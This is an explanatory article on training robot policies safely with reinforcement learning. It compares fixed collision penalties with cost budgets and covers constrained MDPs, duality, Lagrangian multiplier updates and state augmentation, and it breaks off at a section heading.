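# Reward Penalties and Cost Budgets for Safe Robot Policies, and What Tighter Budgets Cost in Task Success

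## Rewards, costs and budgets in robot learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that scored well. Roboticists use it for walking, grasping and navigation, and they do most of the training in simulation, where a collision harms nobody. Outside the simulator, a score that counts only progress on the task is a problem because it gives no weight to hitting people or furniture. Engineers can subtract a penalty from the score for each unsafe event, or they can count unsafe events separately and limit their number. The choice affects how safe the robot is and how much of its task it completes.

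### How a robot learns from reward

A household robot might have to find a mug in an unfamiliar flat. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated task of this kind, in which a robot must travel through several rooms to find an object named in an instruction. At every moment the robot receives camera images and readings from its own joints, and it must choose an action, such as turning, rolling forward or stopping. The robot's **policy** is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In current work the policy is a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each possible action, so the robot sometimes tries alternatives.

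One attempt at the task is an episode. At each step of the episode the training software issues a **reward**, a number for progress on the task: perhaps 10 points for finding the mug and a small bonus for getting closer. The total over the episode is the **return**. Flats differ and the policy is partly random, so the return varies, and training aims at its average over very many episodes. With rₜ for the reward at step t and E for that average (the "expected" value), the objective is:

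maximise E[ Σₜ rₜ ]

Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, uses plain sums in its experiments. These are easier to interpret than discounted sums when measuring collisions, because the total is simply the number of collisions.

During training, the robot runs some episodes, the software adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely, and the cycle repeats. This takes many repetitions: Zhang and colleagues trained for 15 million steps on the object-finding task.

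Now suppose the shortest route to the mug runs between a table and a chair, and the robot sometimes bumps into them. The reward does not include anything about furniture, so if squeezing through saves time, training will make the robot more likely to do it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a well-known example of this problem, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The robot can do this without malfunctioning, because the designer's objective covers only the box.

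### A penalty for each bump, or a budget of bumps

Both remedies use a **cost**, a number separate from the reward that is assigned at each step for unsafe behaviour. In the simplest version, it is 1 when the robot bumps into something and 0 otherwise.

With a **fixed penalty**, the designer chooses a penalty coefficient λ before training. It states how much reward one unit of cost is worth. The software multiplies the cost by λ and subtracts the product from the reward:

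maximise E[ Σₜ (rₜ − λcₜ) ]

The policy is trained to collect as much reward as possible after λ is subtracted for every bump. Papers also call this reward shaping. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the objective equals expected return minus λ times expected total cost. The coefficient λ is the extra reward needed to offset one more bump.

With a **cost budget**, the designer leaves the reward alone and writes down a limit d on the expected total cost of an episode:

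maximise E[ Σₜ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σₜ cₜ ] ≤ d

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that bump into things no more than d times per episode on average. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is within the budget. This problem is called a **constrained Markov decision process** (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task like the mug hunt. It specifies the situations that can arise, the actions available, the probability that an action in one situation leads to another, and the reward. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own limit, so a designer can set a much lower limit on contact with a hot stove than on bumps into furniture.

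An invented example shows the difference between a penalty and a budget. Finding the mug earns 10 points, nothing else is rewarded, and only two policies are available. The hasty policy finds the mug in 90% of episodes and averages 3 bumps per episode, while the careful one finds it in 80% and averages half a bump. At a penalty coefficient of 0.3, the hasty policy scores 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 and the careful one 8 − 0.15 = 7.85, so training favours the hasty policy. At 0.5, the scores are 7.5 and 7.75, so training favours the careful one. The two policies tie at 0.4, but the designer could calculate that figure only by knowing beforehand how both would perform. A budget of one bump per episode rules out the hasty policy directly.

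OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced a set of simulated test environments, makes the same comparison with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under a fixed penalty the designer sets the fine at the start and never changes it, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a budget the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. (The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier.)

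Ray and colleagues also prefer limits because, they argue, safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. A threshold can express this, but a penalty cannot, because it keeps rewarding every further reduction. The argument works better for scuffed chair legs than for injuries to people, where few designers would want to set a limit above zero.

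Neither method addresses harm that the cost leaves out. Amodei and colleagues note that a designer can penalise breaking a vase only after thinking of the vase, and that a home or office contains many other things a robot could damage, from electrical sockets to the walls. Critics of constrained training therefore say that it moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost without solving it. Ray and colleagues answer that software can learn costs from human judgements, as it can rewards, and that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" stays relevant whatever the robot is building. They conjecture that specifying costs separately is easier and more robust. The objection still applies to every result about budgets, because a robot can stay within its budget while causing harm that the cost doesn't measure.

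### Limits on the average, on the chance of a bad episode, and at every step

A budget on expected cost limits only the average, so it doesn't distinguish between policies whose costs are spread differently across episodes. Suppose one robot bumps into something exactly once in every episode, while another completes 99 episodes without a collision, then gets stuck against a cabinet in the hundredth and hits it 100 times. Both average one bump per episode and meet a budget of one, though few households would consider them equally safe.

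A stronger kind of requirement limits the chance of a bad episode:

P(at least one bump in the episode) ≤ δ

With δ at 0.01, the robot that jams itself once in a hundred episodes passes, while the robot that bumps once in every episode fails. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe that many robotic specifications naturally limit the probability of a bad episode, and that this is not equivalent to limiting expected total cost. Some designers limit the chance that an episode's total cost exceeds a chosen figure, so a single bump need not make an episode bad.

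A limit on expected cost also limits the probability of an unsafe episode, but not the reverse. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe moment cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe moments. A budget of 0.01 bumps per episode therefore ensures that at most one episode in a hundred contains a bump. But this budget may be far stricter than necessary. The robot that jams itself satisfies the 1% limit on bad episodes but exceeds a budget of 0.01 a hundredfold. Researchers often accept this excess caution because limits on probability are hard to train against directly. An expected total cost has the same mathematical structure as an expected return, so the same algorithms can estimate both.

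The strictest kind is an **every-step safety rule**, which must hold at each moment and not only on average over episodes. Wachi and colleagues define it as requiring the cost to stay below a threshold at every step with probability 1. Some papers use "every step" more loosely and limit only the average cost at each step, which still permits an occasional violation. Rules also differ in how easily a robot can check them. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates constraints with a formula that a computer can evaluate, such as a cap on joint speed, from constraints in systems too complex for a formula, where the software must learn a function that classifies actions as acceptable or not. For example, the software would have to learn to predict whether a push will topple a stack of plates.

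When costs are never negative, the three requirements are equivalent at a budget of zero, because the average cost can be zero only if the probability of a bump is zero. At any budget above zero the requirements differ, and meeting the budget does not guarantee anything about a particular episode. Real robots often combine requirements of different strengths. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) notes that limits on what the motors may do are typically absolute, while limits on where the robot may go can be softer.

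### Vision-language-action models

Much of the recent interest in cost budgets concerns **vision-language-action models** (VLAs), a new kind of policy. A VLA is a large neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder converts the images into numerical features. A language model combines those features with the instruction and, in some systems, with readings of the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into commands, such as a speed for the gripper or a short sequence of movements.

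Most VLAs learn by imitation. Engineers collect recordings of robots doing tasks correctly, often under a human operator's control, and train the network to predict the recorded action from the images and the instruction. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Imitation involves neither reward nor cost. The network learns whatever care the demonstrations contain, and designers can set a limit on bumps only if they add a later stage of reinforcement learning. In that stage the reward depends on the instruction, so finding the mug earns points if the instruction named the mug and nothing if it named a book.

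A VLA also has less information than the simulator that computes its costs. The simulator has the position of every object and can register every contact, while the policy has only its sensors. Zhang and colleagues include a class of violation that arises from this gap, in which the robot hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but that has left the camera's view. To avoid such collisions, the policy must retain some of what it saw.

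### Measuring success and safety

Three measures recur in the experiments on these policies.

- **Task success rate** is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task, safely or not.
- **Safe success rate** is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without any safety violation.
- **Cumulative cost** is the average total of safety violations in an episode, over all the types of violation that the experimenters count.

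The safe success rate can never exceed the task success rate, but the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a robot finds the mug in 60 of 100 episodes, 50 of them without a bump. After further training on reward alone, it finds the mug in 80 episodes, but only 30 are free of bumps. Task success has risen by 20 points, while safe success has fallen by 20. Safe success falls here because some episodes that used to end in success without a bump now include one, as happens when the robot replaces a slower route with a faster, rougher one in every episode. If training had only turned failures into successes with bumps, the safe success rate would have stayed the same.

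Cumulative cost can also rise with task success. Zhang and colleagues tested VLAs on a simulated task that requires a robot to find an object and then pick it up. A VLA trained only by imitation had a success rate of 14% and a cumulative cost of about 14, while one also trained with reinforcement learning for task reward alone had a success rate of 60.5% and a cumulative cost of about 43. But on the two simpler tasks they tested, finding an object and picking one up, the reward-trained model had a higher success rate and a somewhat lower cost, perhaps because a robot that can head straight for its target wanders less.

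Each measure also leaves something out. Safe success rate treats an episode with one light touch the same as an episode with fifty hard collisions. Cumulative cost separates them, but a robot that never moves gets zero, the best possible score. Neither measure can be calculated from the other, because an average of 43 violations may come from nearly every episode or from a few episodes with very many violations.

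### Origins of the cost budget

The mathematics of cost budgets is older than the neural networks now trained with it. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied how a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, can minimise one cost while keeping the others within limits. Linear programming can solve such problems exactly when the number of situations is finite and their probabilities are known, but a robot with cameras and many joints meets neither condition. Amodei and colleagues (2016) brought the question to a wider machine-learning audience, suggesting that designers usually mean "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". One possible remedy they mentioned was to give a robot a limited "budget" of impact. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*,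 presented what they described as the first general-purpose method for training neural-network policies to a cost limit with guarantees that they nearly meet it at each update, and tested it on simulated walking robots. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, with separate rewards and costs in every environment, and Ray and colleagues proposed in the accompanying paper that the field adopt constrained training as its standard formalism. Zhang and colleagues applied the same formalism to VLAs in 2025, in what they believed to be the first systematic attempt.

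## What mathematics says about penalties and limits

The mug example left out the possibility that a robot can mix a hasty and a careful way of doing a task, using one in some episodes and the other in the rest. Mixing gives budgets an advantage over penalties beyond convenience, because the best policy within a budget can be a mixture that no fixed penalty makes the only best choice.

### Two routes and a budget of a quarter

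Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The short route gives a return of 10 and causes 1 collision. The long route gives a return of 6 and causes none. The budget is an average of 0.25 collisions per trip. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, it expects p collisions per trip and a return of 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. This return rises with p, but the budget limits p to 0.25, so the best feasible policy takes the short route a quarter of the time and has an expected return of 7.

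With a fixed penalty of λ per collision, the objective becomes:

6 + 4p − λp = 6 + (4 − λ)p

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end unless the line is flat. Below a coefficient of 4, the best policy always takes the short route and has four times the permitted collisions. Above 4, it always takes the long route and earns 6, one point less than the budget allows. At exactly 4, every value of p scores 6, so the objective doesn't favour a quarter over a half or 1. Raising the coefficient from 3.9 to 4.1 would therefore cut collisions from one per trip to none.

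Choosing different rewards for the two routes would not help. If the short route has reward a and the long route has reward b, the expected reward is b + (a − b)p, which is still a straight line in p. A budget can select p = 0.25 because it applies to the average over many trips, which cannot be determined from any single trip.

Real training is less abrupt because many algorithms add a small bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, to keep the robot trying alternatives. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this bonus makes the best policy change more smoothly with the coefficient. The designer still has little room for error. If the bonus has a weight of 0.1 in the two-route example, a coefficient of about 4.11 does produce short trips 25% of the time, but a coefficient 0.2 lower produces them 71% of the time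 and one 0.2 higher only 4%.

### Why a weighted sum stops at corners

To generalise the example, we can plot each policy as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected return on the vertical. The two routes are the points (0, 6) and (1, 10), and their mixtures form the straight segment between them. With more routes, the mixtures fill a polygon. Training with a fixed penalty λ finds where a line of slope λ, moved upwards, last touches the polygon. This is a corner, unless the line has the same slope as an upper edge, in which case it touches the whole edge. A budget of d instead selects the highest point on or to the left of the vertical line at d, which usually lies partway along an edge.

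Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) summarises the general results for problems with finitely many situations and actions. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained one (CMDP) may not. With n budgets, some optimal policy randomises in at most n situations, so a robot with a single collision budget needs to randomise in at most one. If random policies are ruled out, the loss in the worst case is as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. The problem also becomes harder to solve, because deciding whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

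However, Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability as reasons to avoid randomising, with autonomous driving as an example. A coin toss would be a poor explanation for an accident. If the designer of the delivery robot rules out randomising, the best feasible policy is to take the long route every time. Any penalty coefficient above 4 also produces that policy, so in this example the budget has an advantage only if randomising is allowed.

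Corners also matter less when a robot can adjust its behaviour continuously. Suppose the robot chooses how much clearance to leave around furniture, and a policy with c expected collisions can earn at most 6 + 4√c. The edge of the achievable set is then a smooth curve, and for a penalty coefficient λ, reward minus penalty is highest at a single point on it, c = 4/λ². A coefficient of 4 gives exactly 0.25 collisions. Any budget between 0 and 1 can be met exactly with the right coefficient, but the designer has to know the curve to calculate it.

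The corner problem gets worse when a policy must meet several requirements at once. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that monitors two regions. From its base the agent must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at base. It can do this by choosing between its available moves with equal probability, which divides its time equally among the three places. No fixed weights reliably produce this policy. Suppose each step at base earns 1 and each step in either region earns w. If w is below 1, the agent goes back and forth and spends half its time at base, leaving only half for the regions, which need two thirds. If w is above 1, it stays in one region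 permanently. If w is exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward. If the two regions have different weights, the agent neglects the one with the lower weight.

### An example in which no coefficient works

In both of these examples, the right policy is at least tied for best at one coefficient. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues that deep learning should use constraints instead of fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, gives an example in which the right choice is never best or tied for best at any coefficient. The problem is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos x, which stands for the task error, while keeping sin x, which stands for the cost, at or below a limit between 0 and 1. Since cos x falls and sin x rises as x grows, the best choice is the largest x that keeps sin x within the limit. For a limit of 0.5, this is x = π/6,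 where cos x is about 0.87.

The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x for a fixed coefficient c. This function is concave, meaning its graph is an arch, so its lowest point is always at an end of the interval. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks every limit below 1. For c above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the cost is zero but the error is at its largest. At c = 1 both ends score 1, while the right answer, π/6, scores about 1.37. Even the exact Lagrange multiplier, which can be calculated here, does not work as a fixed coefficient.

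If the limit of 0.5 applies to an average, the chooser can pick 0 half the time and π/2 the other half. The averages of sin x and cos x are then both 0.5, and the average of cos x is well below its value of 0.87 at π/6. At c = 1, all mixtures of 0 and π/2 tie, as in the two-route example.

Whether mixing makes sense depends on the application. Ramirez and colleagues discuss, for example, a neural network that has to fit in a device's memory. A network that is too large half the time and very small the other half is useless, so the cosine example describes that problem well. The example applies much less to a robot with an average collision budget, because the robot can switch between policies from one episode to the next and stay within its budget.

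### Tuning and accountability

The failure of equivalence is one of three arguments that Ramirez and colleagues make. Another is that coefficients are hard to tune, because the level of cost a given coefficient will produce is hard to predict. That level depends on the units of reward and cost, the shape of the trade-off and any other penalties in the sum. In the two-route example, rescaling the returns from 10 and 6 to 100 and 60 raises the critical coefficient from 4 to 40, while the budget of 0.25 still sets the same limit.

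Finding a penalty coefficient that meets a limit can take several training runs. In one example, a network that classifies handwritten digits may use at most 50% of its connections. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Repeatedly halving the interval between those coefficients reached 50.5% after five more runs, within the tolerance of one percentage point. A constrained method can solve the same problem in one run.

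In another experiment, they trained a classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients, from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They also tried an adjustable multiplier, using the same 20 values as step sizes, which set how fast the multiplier changes. Fifteen of these step sizes reached the target. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to it.

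This is good evidence that step sizes are easier to tune than coefficients on this problem, but it does not rule out a coefficient that works. Ramirez and colleagues say a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find one, and their multiplier settled at 1.83. Neither experiment involves reinforcement learning, where each run is noisier and usually much longer. Longer runs make repeated tuning slower, but noise also makes a multiplier harder to adjust.

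Ramirez and colleagues' remaining argument is about accountability. A budget is a claim about the trained system that other people can check and dispute, and they can see when a team relaxes it. In the two-route example, lowering the penalty coefficient from 5 to 3 takes the robot from no collisions to one on every trip, yet the change looks like routine tuning in the training records. Because this argument is about how organisations work, it holds even where the mathematics favours neither method. However, a company can train with a fixed penalty and still publish a maximum collision rate, test the robot against it and refuse to ship a robot that fails. Ramirez and colleagues accept that people can measure the level reached under a penalty, but object that the formulation contains no limit to compare it with. An outside standard or a customer's contract can supply that limit.

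They also restrict their claim. It covers requirements that are non-negotiable and that designers handle with a fixed weighted sum. For a soft preference, such as smoother motion, or for a quantity with no clear threshold, they accept that a penalty may describe the problem better. They discuss four practical objections as well:

- Fixed penalties fit existing training software and need no extra machinery. They reply that an adjustable multiplier keeps most of the same software, and in their two timing comparisons it added about 5% and under 2% to the length of a run.
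- Moderate tuning often gives an acceptable trade-off. They agree, but say that an acceptable trade-off is different from meeting a requirement.
- Constrained problems can be hard to solve, and training can oscillate or diverge. On their own cosine example, the plain Lagrangian method fails to converge, and they recover the right answer only by damping the changes in the multiplier.
- A system can meet a constraint in training and break it on new data. They reply that penalties offer no better protection.

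The last two objections are serious for robots. A designer can state a safety requirement as a budget, but still needs an algorithm that finds a feasible policy and a simulator whose collisions resemble real ones. As the replies show, fixed penalties have similar weaknesses. That is a reason not to prefer penalties, but it does not make constrained training reliable.

### What duality guarantees

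It would be wrong to conclude that penalties and budgets have little to do with each other. A branch of optimisation called duality theory connects them closely. For a budget d and any coefficient λ of at least zero, let D(λ) be the largest value that any policy can achieve for:

expected return − λ (expected cost − d)

D(λ) is never lower than the best return within the budget. A feasible policy has an expected cost of at most d, so the bracket is zero or negative and subtracting it never lowers the score. In the two-route example, the short route scores 10 − 0.75λ and the long route scores 6 + 0.25λ. D(λ) is the larger of these scores, and its lowest value is 7, at λ = 4. The best return within the budget is also 7, so the difference between the two, called the duality gap, is zero.

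Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, provided that some policy stays strictly within the budget (Slater's condition). The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the robot takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Return and cost are weighted sums over this record. Any mixture of two achievable records is also the record of some policy, just as the mixtures of two routes filled the segment between them. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, so the best return under a budget halfway between two others is at least the average of their best returns. A standard theorem then gives a gap of zero.

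The theorem covers all possible policies, but a robot uses a neural network with a fixed number of parameters. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the network can closely imitate any policy. An imitation error of ε in each situation changes the occupation measure by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the error can grow a hundredfold, so the result is weaker for long tasks.

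Zero duality gap means that, at the right multiplier, the constrained optimum is among the policies that maximise the penalised objective, but many other policies may maximise it too. In the two-route example at λ = 4, one of these always takes the short route and exceeds the budget fourfold. Paternain and colleagues write that weights and limits trace the same set of best trade-offs, and they call the two problems equivalent. Two years later, the same four researchers wrote in the monitoring paper that constrained learning can solve problems that fixed weights cannot. These statements are compatible because the equivalence applies to the optimal value, which is 7 in the two-route example, and not to the policy that training returns.

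Szepesvári uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difficulty. If Bob chooses each move with equal probability, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She can prevent him from exploiting her choices only by also playing each move with equal probability. Similarly, many policies may be best against the right multiplier, but only the constrained optimum remains best if the multiplier can change in response. Yu and colleagues describe how the multiplier responds to a fixed policy. Its best response is zero when the cost is under budget and its maximum value when the cost is over. The policy and the multiplier therefore both change abruptly, and training that adjusts a multiplier can swing between cautious and reckless policies.

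The zero-gap theorem also assumes a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies policies that must meet their limits in the worst of several possible environments, and gives an example with a gap above zero. The gap disappears when only one environment is possible. The single-environment proof does not extend to several environments because the policy that reproduces a given mixture in one may not reproduce it in another. This restriction is substantial for a robot whose simulator only approximates the real world.

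### Penalties that do enforce a limit

Some penalties enforce a limit without a perfectly chosen coefficient. The simplest case is a limit of zero collisions. If the robot has finitely many situations and actions, and some policy causes no collisions, then every sufficiently large coefficient gives a policy with the highest return among collision-free policies. In the two-route example, any coefficient above 4 works.

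However, the coefficient may have to be very large. If the short route causes a collision only once in a thousand trips, its penalised score is 10 − 0.001λ, and the long route scores higher only when λ exceeds 4,000. When the robot can adjust its clearance continuously, the expected cost is 4/λ², which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite coefficient is enough.

For limits above zero, a designer can penalise only the excess over the budget:

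expected return − λ max(0, expected cost − d)

In the two-route example, this objective rises with p until p reaches 0.25, because there is no excess up to that point. Above 0.25, each unit of p adds 4 to the objective and subtracts λ, so for every λ above 4 the maximum is at exactly 0.25. Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty. The designer needs a coefficient larger than the optimal multiplier, which is much easier to choose than one equal to it. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties on violations from their criticism.

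However, the excess in an exact penalty depends on the average over many episodes, so the penalty is not an ordinary reward. Penalizing the excess in each episode separately brings back the all-or-nothing choice. A single short trip has 1 collision and exceeds the budget by 0.75, so it scores 10 − 0.75λ. The robot always takes the short route when λ is below about 5.3 and never takes it when λ is above that.

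Squaring the excess over the limit makes the penalty smoother and easier to optimise, but it barely penalises small violations. If the penalty is (λ/2)(p − 0.25)² for a collision rate p above 0.25, the best p is 0.25 + 4/λ, which is still 0.29 when λ is 100. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) avoid this in *CSPO* by combining a Lagrange multiplier with a squared penalty that is zero whenever the policy is within budget. They prove that the combined problem has the same KKT solutions as the original, meaning the same policies satisfy the standard conditions for a constrained optimum. They also report that methods using penalties alone need careful tuning and often large penalty factors, and that otherwise the policies are too cautious or keep breaking the limit.

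### Putting the budget into the state

Giving the policy more information is another way to make a reward express a limit. The state of a Markov decision process is everything the policy may use to choose an action. Suppose an episode consists of four deliveries and the robot may have at most one collision in total, which is still 0.25 per delivery. The best plan uses the short route once and the long route three times, for a return of 28. A policy cannot carry out this plan if the state contains only the robot's position, because the state is then the same at the start of every delivery. If the policy chooses the short route with probability 0.25 each time, the robot has two or more collisions in about 26% of episodes.

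If the state also contains the remaining budget, the policy can use the short route while the budget is 1 and the long route once it is 0. The reward can then depend on whether the robot has exceeded its budget, as in Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues published in 2022. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes the Sauté RL reward as unchanged while the remaining budget is zero or more and minus infinity when it is negative. A policy that maximises this reward has probability zero of exceeding the budget.

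Sauté RL therefore enforces a stricter requirement than a limit on the average. In the original two-route problem, with single trips and a budget of 0.25, one collision exceeds the budget, so the robot always takes the long route and earns 6 instead of 7. The infinite penalty is also awkward to analyze mathematically. The 2026 paper uses a bounded reward and penalizes the robot according to changes in its recorded budget use, which makes it possible to prove bounds on both lost return and constraint violation.

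In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the accumulated cost to the state and, if an episode goes over the limit, subtract λ times its total cost from the reward. An infinite λ enforces the limit on every episode. They also prove that a finite λ above a certain size keeps the expected cost within the limit. For the two-route problem with single trips, their formula gives a λ of 16. The robot then takes the long route and is feasible, but it still earns 6. The theorem guarantees feasibility, but not the best return the average budget permits.

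Their bounds can be very conservative. In the four-delivery example, their formula gives a coefficient of 1,200 to keep the chance of exceeding the budget at or below 1%, though any coefficient above 3 prevents overruns altogether. Jiang and colleagues suggest raising λ gradually until the policy is feasible, or lowering it if the policy becomes too conservative. This works, but it brings back some of the tuning that a budget was meant to remove.

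Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the Lagrange multiplier to the state. They train one policy to act optimally for every value of the multiplier, which keeps changing after training, while the robot works. Suppose the two-route robot's multiplier starts at 0, rises by 0.75 after each collision and falls by 0.25 after each trip without one. The robot takes the short route six times, which brings the multiplier to 4.5. It then takes the long route three times (if it chooses the long route in a tie), and the multiplier falls to 3.75. One short trip brings it back to 4.5. This cycle then repeats, so one trip in four is short and the average return is 7.

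The robot never settles on a single policy, nor does it choose between policies at random. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that its long-run averages still meet the requirements with probability 1 and that its return comes close to the constrained optimum. Their proof assumes, among other things, that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin. Because the guarantee covers only long-run averages, the six collisions at the start don't affect it, though they would matter to the furniture's owner. All these methods also require the robot to track its costs while it works. This is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot has to detect its own collisions.

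### Is one reward enough?

These results bear on a wider dispute about whether a single reward can express everything a designer might want. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the related, more ambitious claim that maximising reward is sufficient to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley dispute this, objecting in particular to conventional reinforcement learning's reliance on a single number.

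Using the CMDP as a test case, Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting unless a problem has no constraints on expected totals. This is because, mathematically, a CMDP cannot in general be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and actions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly shows that no stationary reward can express a larger class of problems that includes CMDPs. A stationary reward depends only on the current state and action and never changes over time.

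Both results hold only under certain conditions, which leaves room to defend the hypothesis. A robot that maximises a single number can keep to a limit if its states include the remaining budget, or if an adjustable multiplier changes its reward over time. Szepesvári recommends understanding single-reward problems thoroughly first, because methods for solving them can serve as components of methods for constrained problems.

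A defender of penalties can also question the preference behind the budget. Someone who wants exactly a quarter of trips to use the short route prefers a mix of the two routes to either one alone. The independence axiom of standard decision theory rules this out, because it implies that a gamble between two options cannot be better than both. On this view, a designer who tolerates some collisions should decide how bad a collision is and accept the policy that follows, whether that is always the short route or always the long one. But a designer may have no such estimate, and may instead have to meet a maximum accident rate set by a regulator or an employer.

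*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify the conditions that a person's goals must satisfy for a single reward to express them, rather than to affirm or refute the hypothesis. This seems the right way to treat safety requirements too. A fixed penalty per collision suits a designer who would accept more collisions for enough extra return. If the designer must instead keep the accident rate below a given figure, a limit on average collisions is more suitable, and a single reward over the original states cannot in general express that limit.

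## How a policy is trained to a cost budget, and what is guaranteed

The most common way to train a policy to a cost budget is the **Lagrangian method**. It scores actions as a fixed penalty does, but replaces the fixed coefficient with a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises the multiplier when the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under.

### One round of training

Training repeats four steps, usually several hundred times.

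1. **Collect episodes.** The robot runs its current policy in the simulator, and the software records the reward and the cost at every step. In the experiments of Belouadah and colleagues, one round used 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, and a training run had 500 rounds.
2. **Estimate return and cost.** The software averages the total cost of these episodes to get an estimate C. Two neural networks, called critics, learn to predict future reward and future cost from each situation. Comparing the predictions with what happened shows how much more reward and how much more cost an action brought than the policy's usual choice.
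3. **Improve the policy.** With the multiplier λ held still, the software makes an action more likely if its extra reward exceeds λ times its extra cost. Many implementations use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one round.
4. **Update the multiplier.** With K for the step size and d for the budget:

λ ← max(0, λ + K (C − d))

The maximum with zero prevents a negative multiplier, which would pay the robot for collisions.

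C is only an estimate. A delivery robot that takes the short route on exactly a quarter of its trips meets a budget of 0.25 collisions per trip. But in a batch of 20 trips, it has seven or more collisions about 21% of the time and three or fewer about 23% of the time. The multiplier changes in response to this chance variation even though the policy has not changed.

### A cycle on the two routes

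The two-route problem, with its budget of 0.25, shows what the update does even without noise. Suppose that every round measures costs exactly and finds the best policy for the current multiplier, which is the short route below 4 and the long route above it. With a step size of 1 and a starting multiplier of 3.85, training goes as follows:

| Round | Multiplier | Best route | Collisions per trip | Return | Next multiplier |
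|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | short | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | long | 0 | 6 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 4.35 | long | 0 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 4.1 | long | 0 | 6 | 3.85 |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats every four rounds. Over the cycle the robot averages 0.25 collisions per trip and a return of 7, which is the best result the budget allows. But no single policy in the cycle averages 0.25 collisions, and one of the four collides on every trip, which is four times the permitted rate. A team that stops training after round 5 and installs that round's policy gets the robot that collides on every trip. To keep the average, the team could save all four policies and draw one at random before each trip. It could also let the multiplier keep changing while the robot works, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose.

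The cycle persists with a smaller step size. At 0.1, the multiplier stays closer to 4, but the costs still repeat the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0. The penalty also takes longer to build up at the start of training. Starting from a multiplier of zero, the robot takes the short route for 54 rounds, compared with 6 rounds at a step size of 1.

Published results can hide such cycles because researchers often average over many successive policies. Belouadah and colleagues report costs over the last 100 rounds. The plain Lagrangian method had a cost of 24.3 against a limit of 25 on a task in which Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, must run without going too fast. But it was over budget in an average of 122 rounds per run. Yu and colleagues logged whole training runs on Ant and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and the plain method was over budget in 38.7% and 41.7% of updates, respectively.

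### Why costs oscillate

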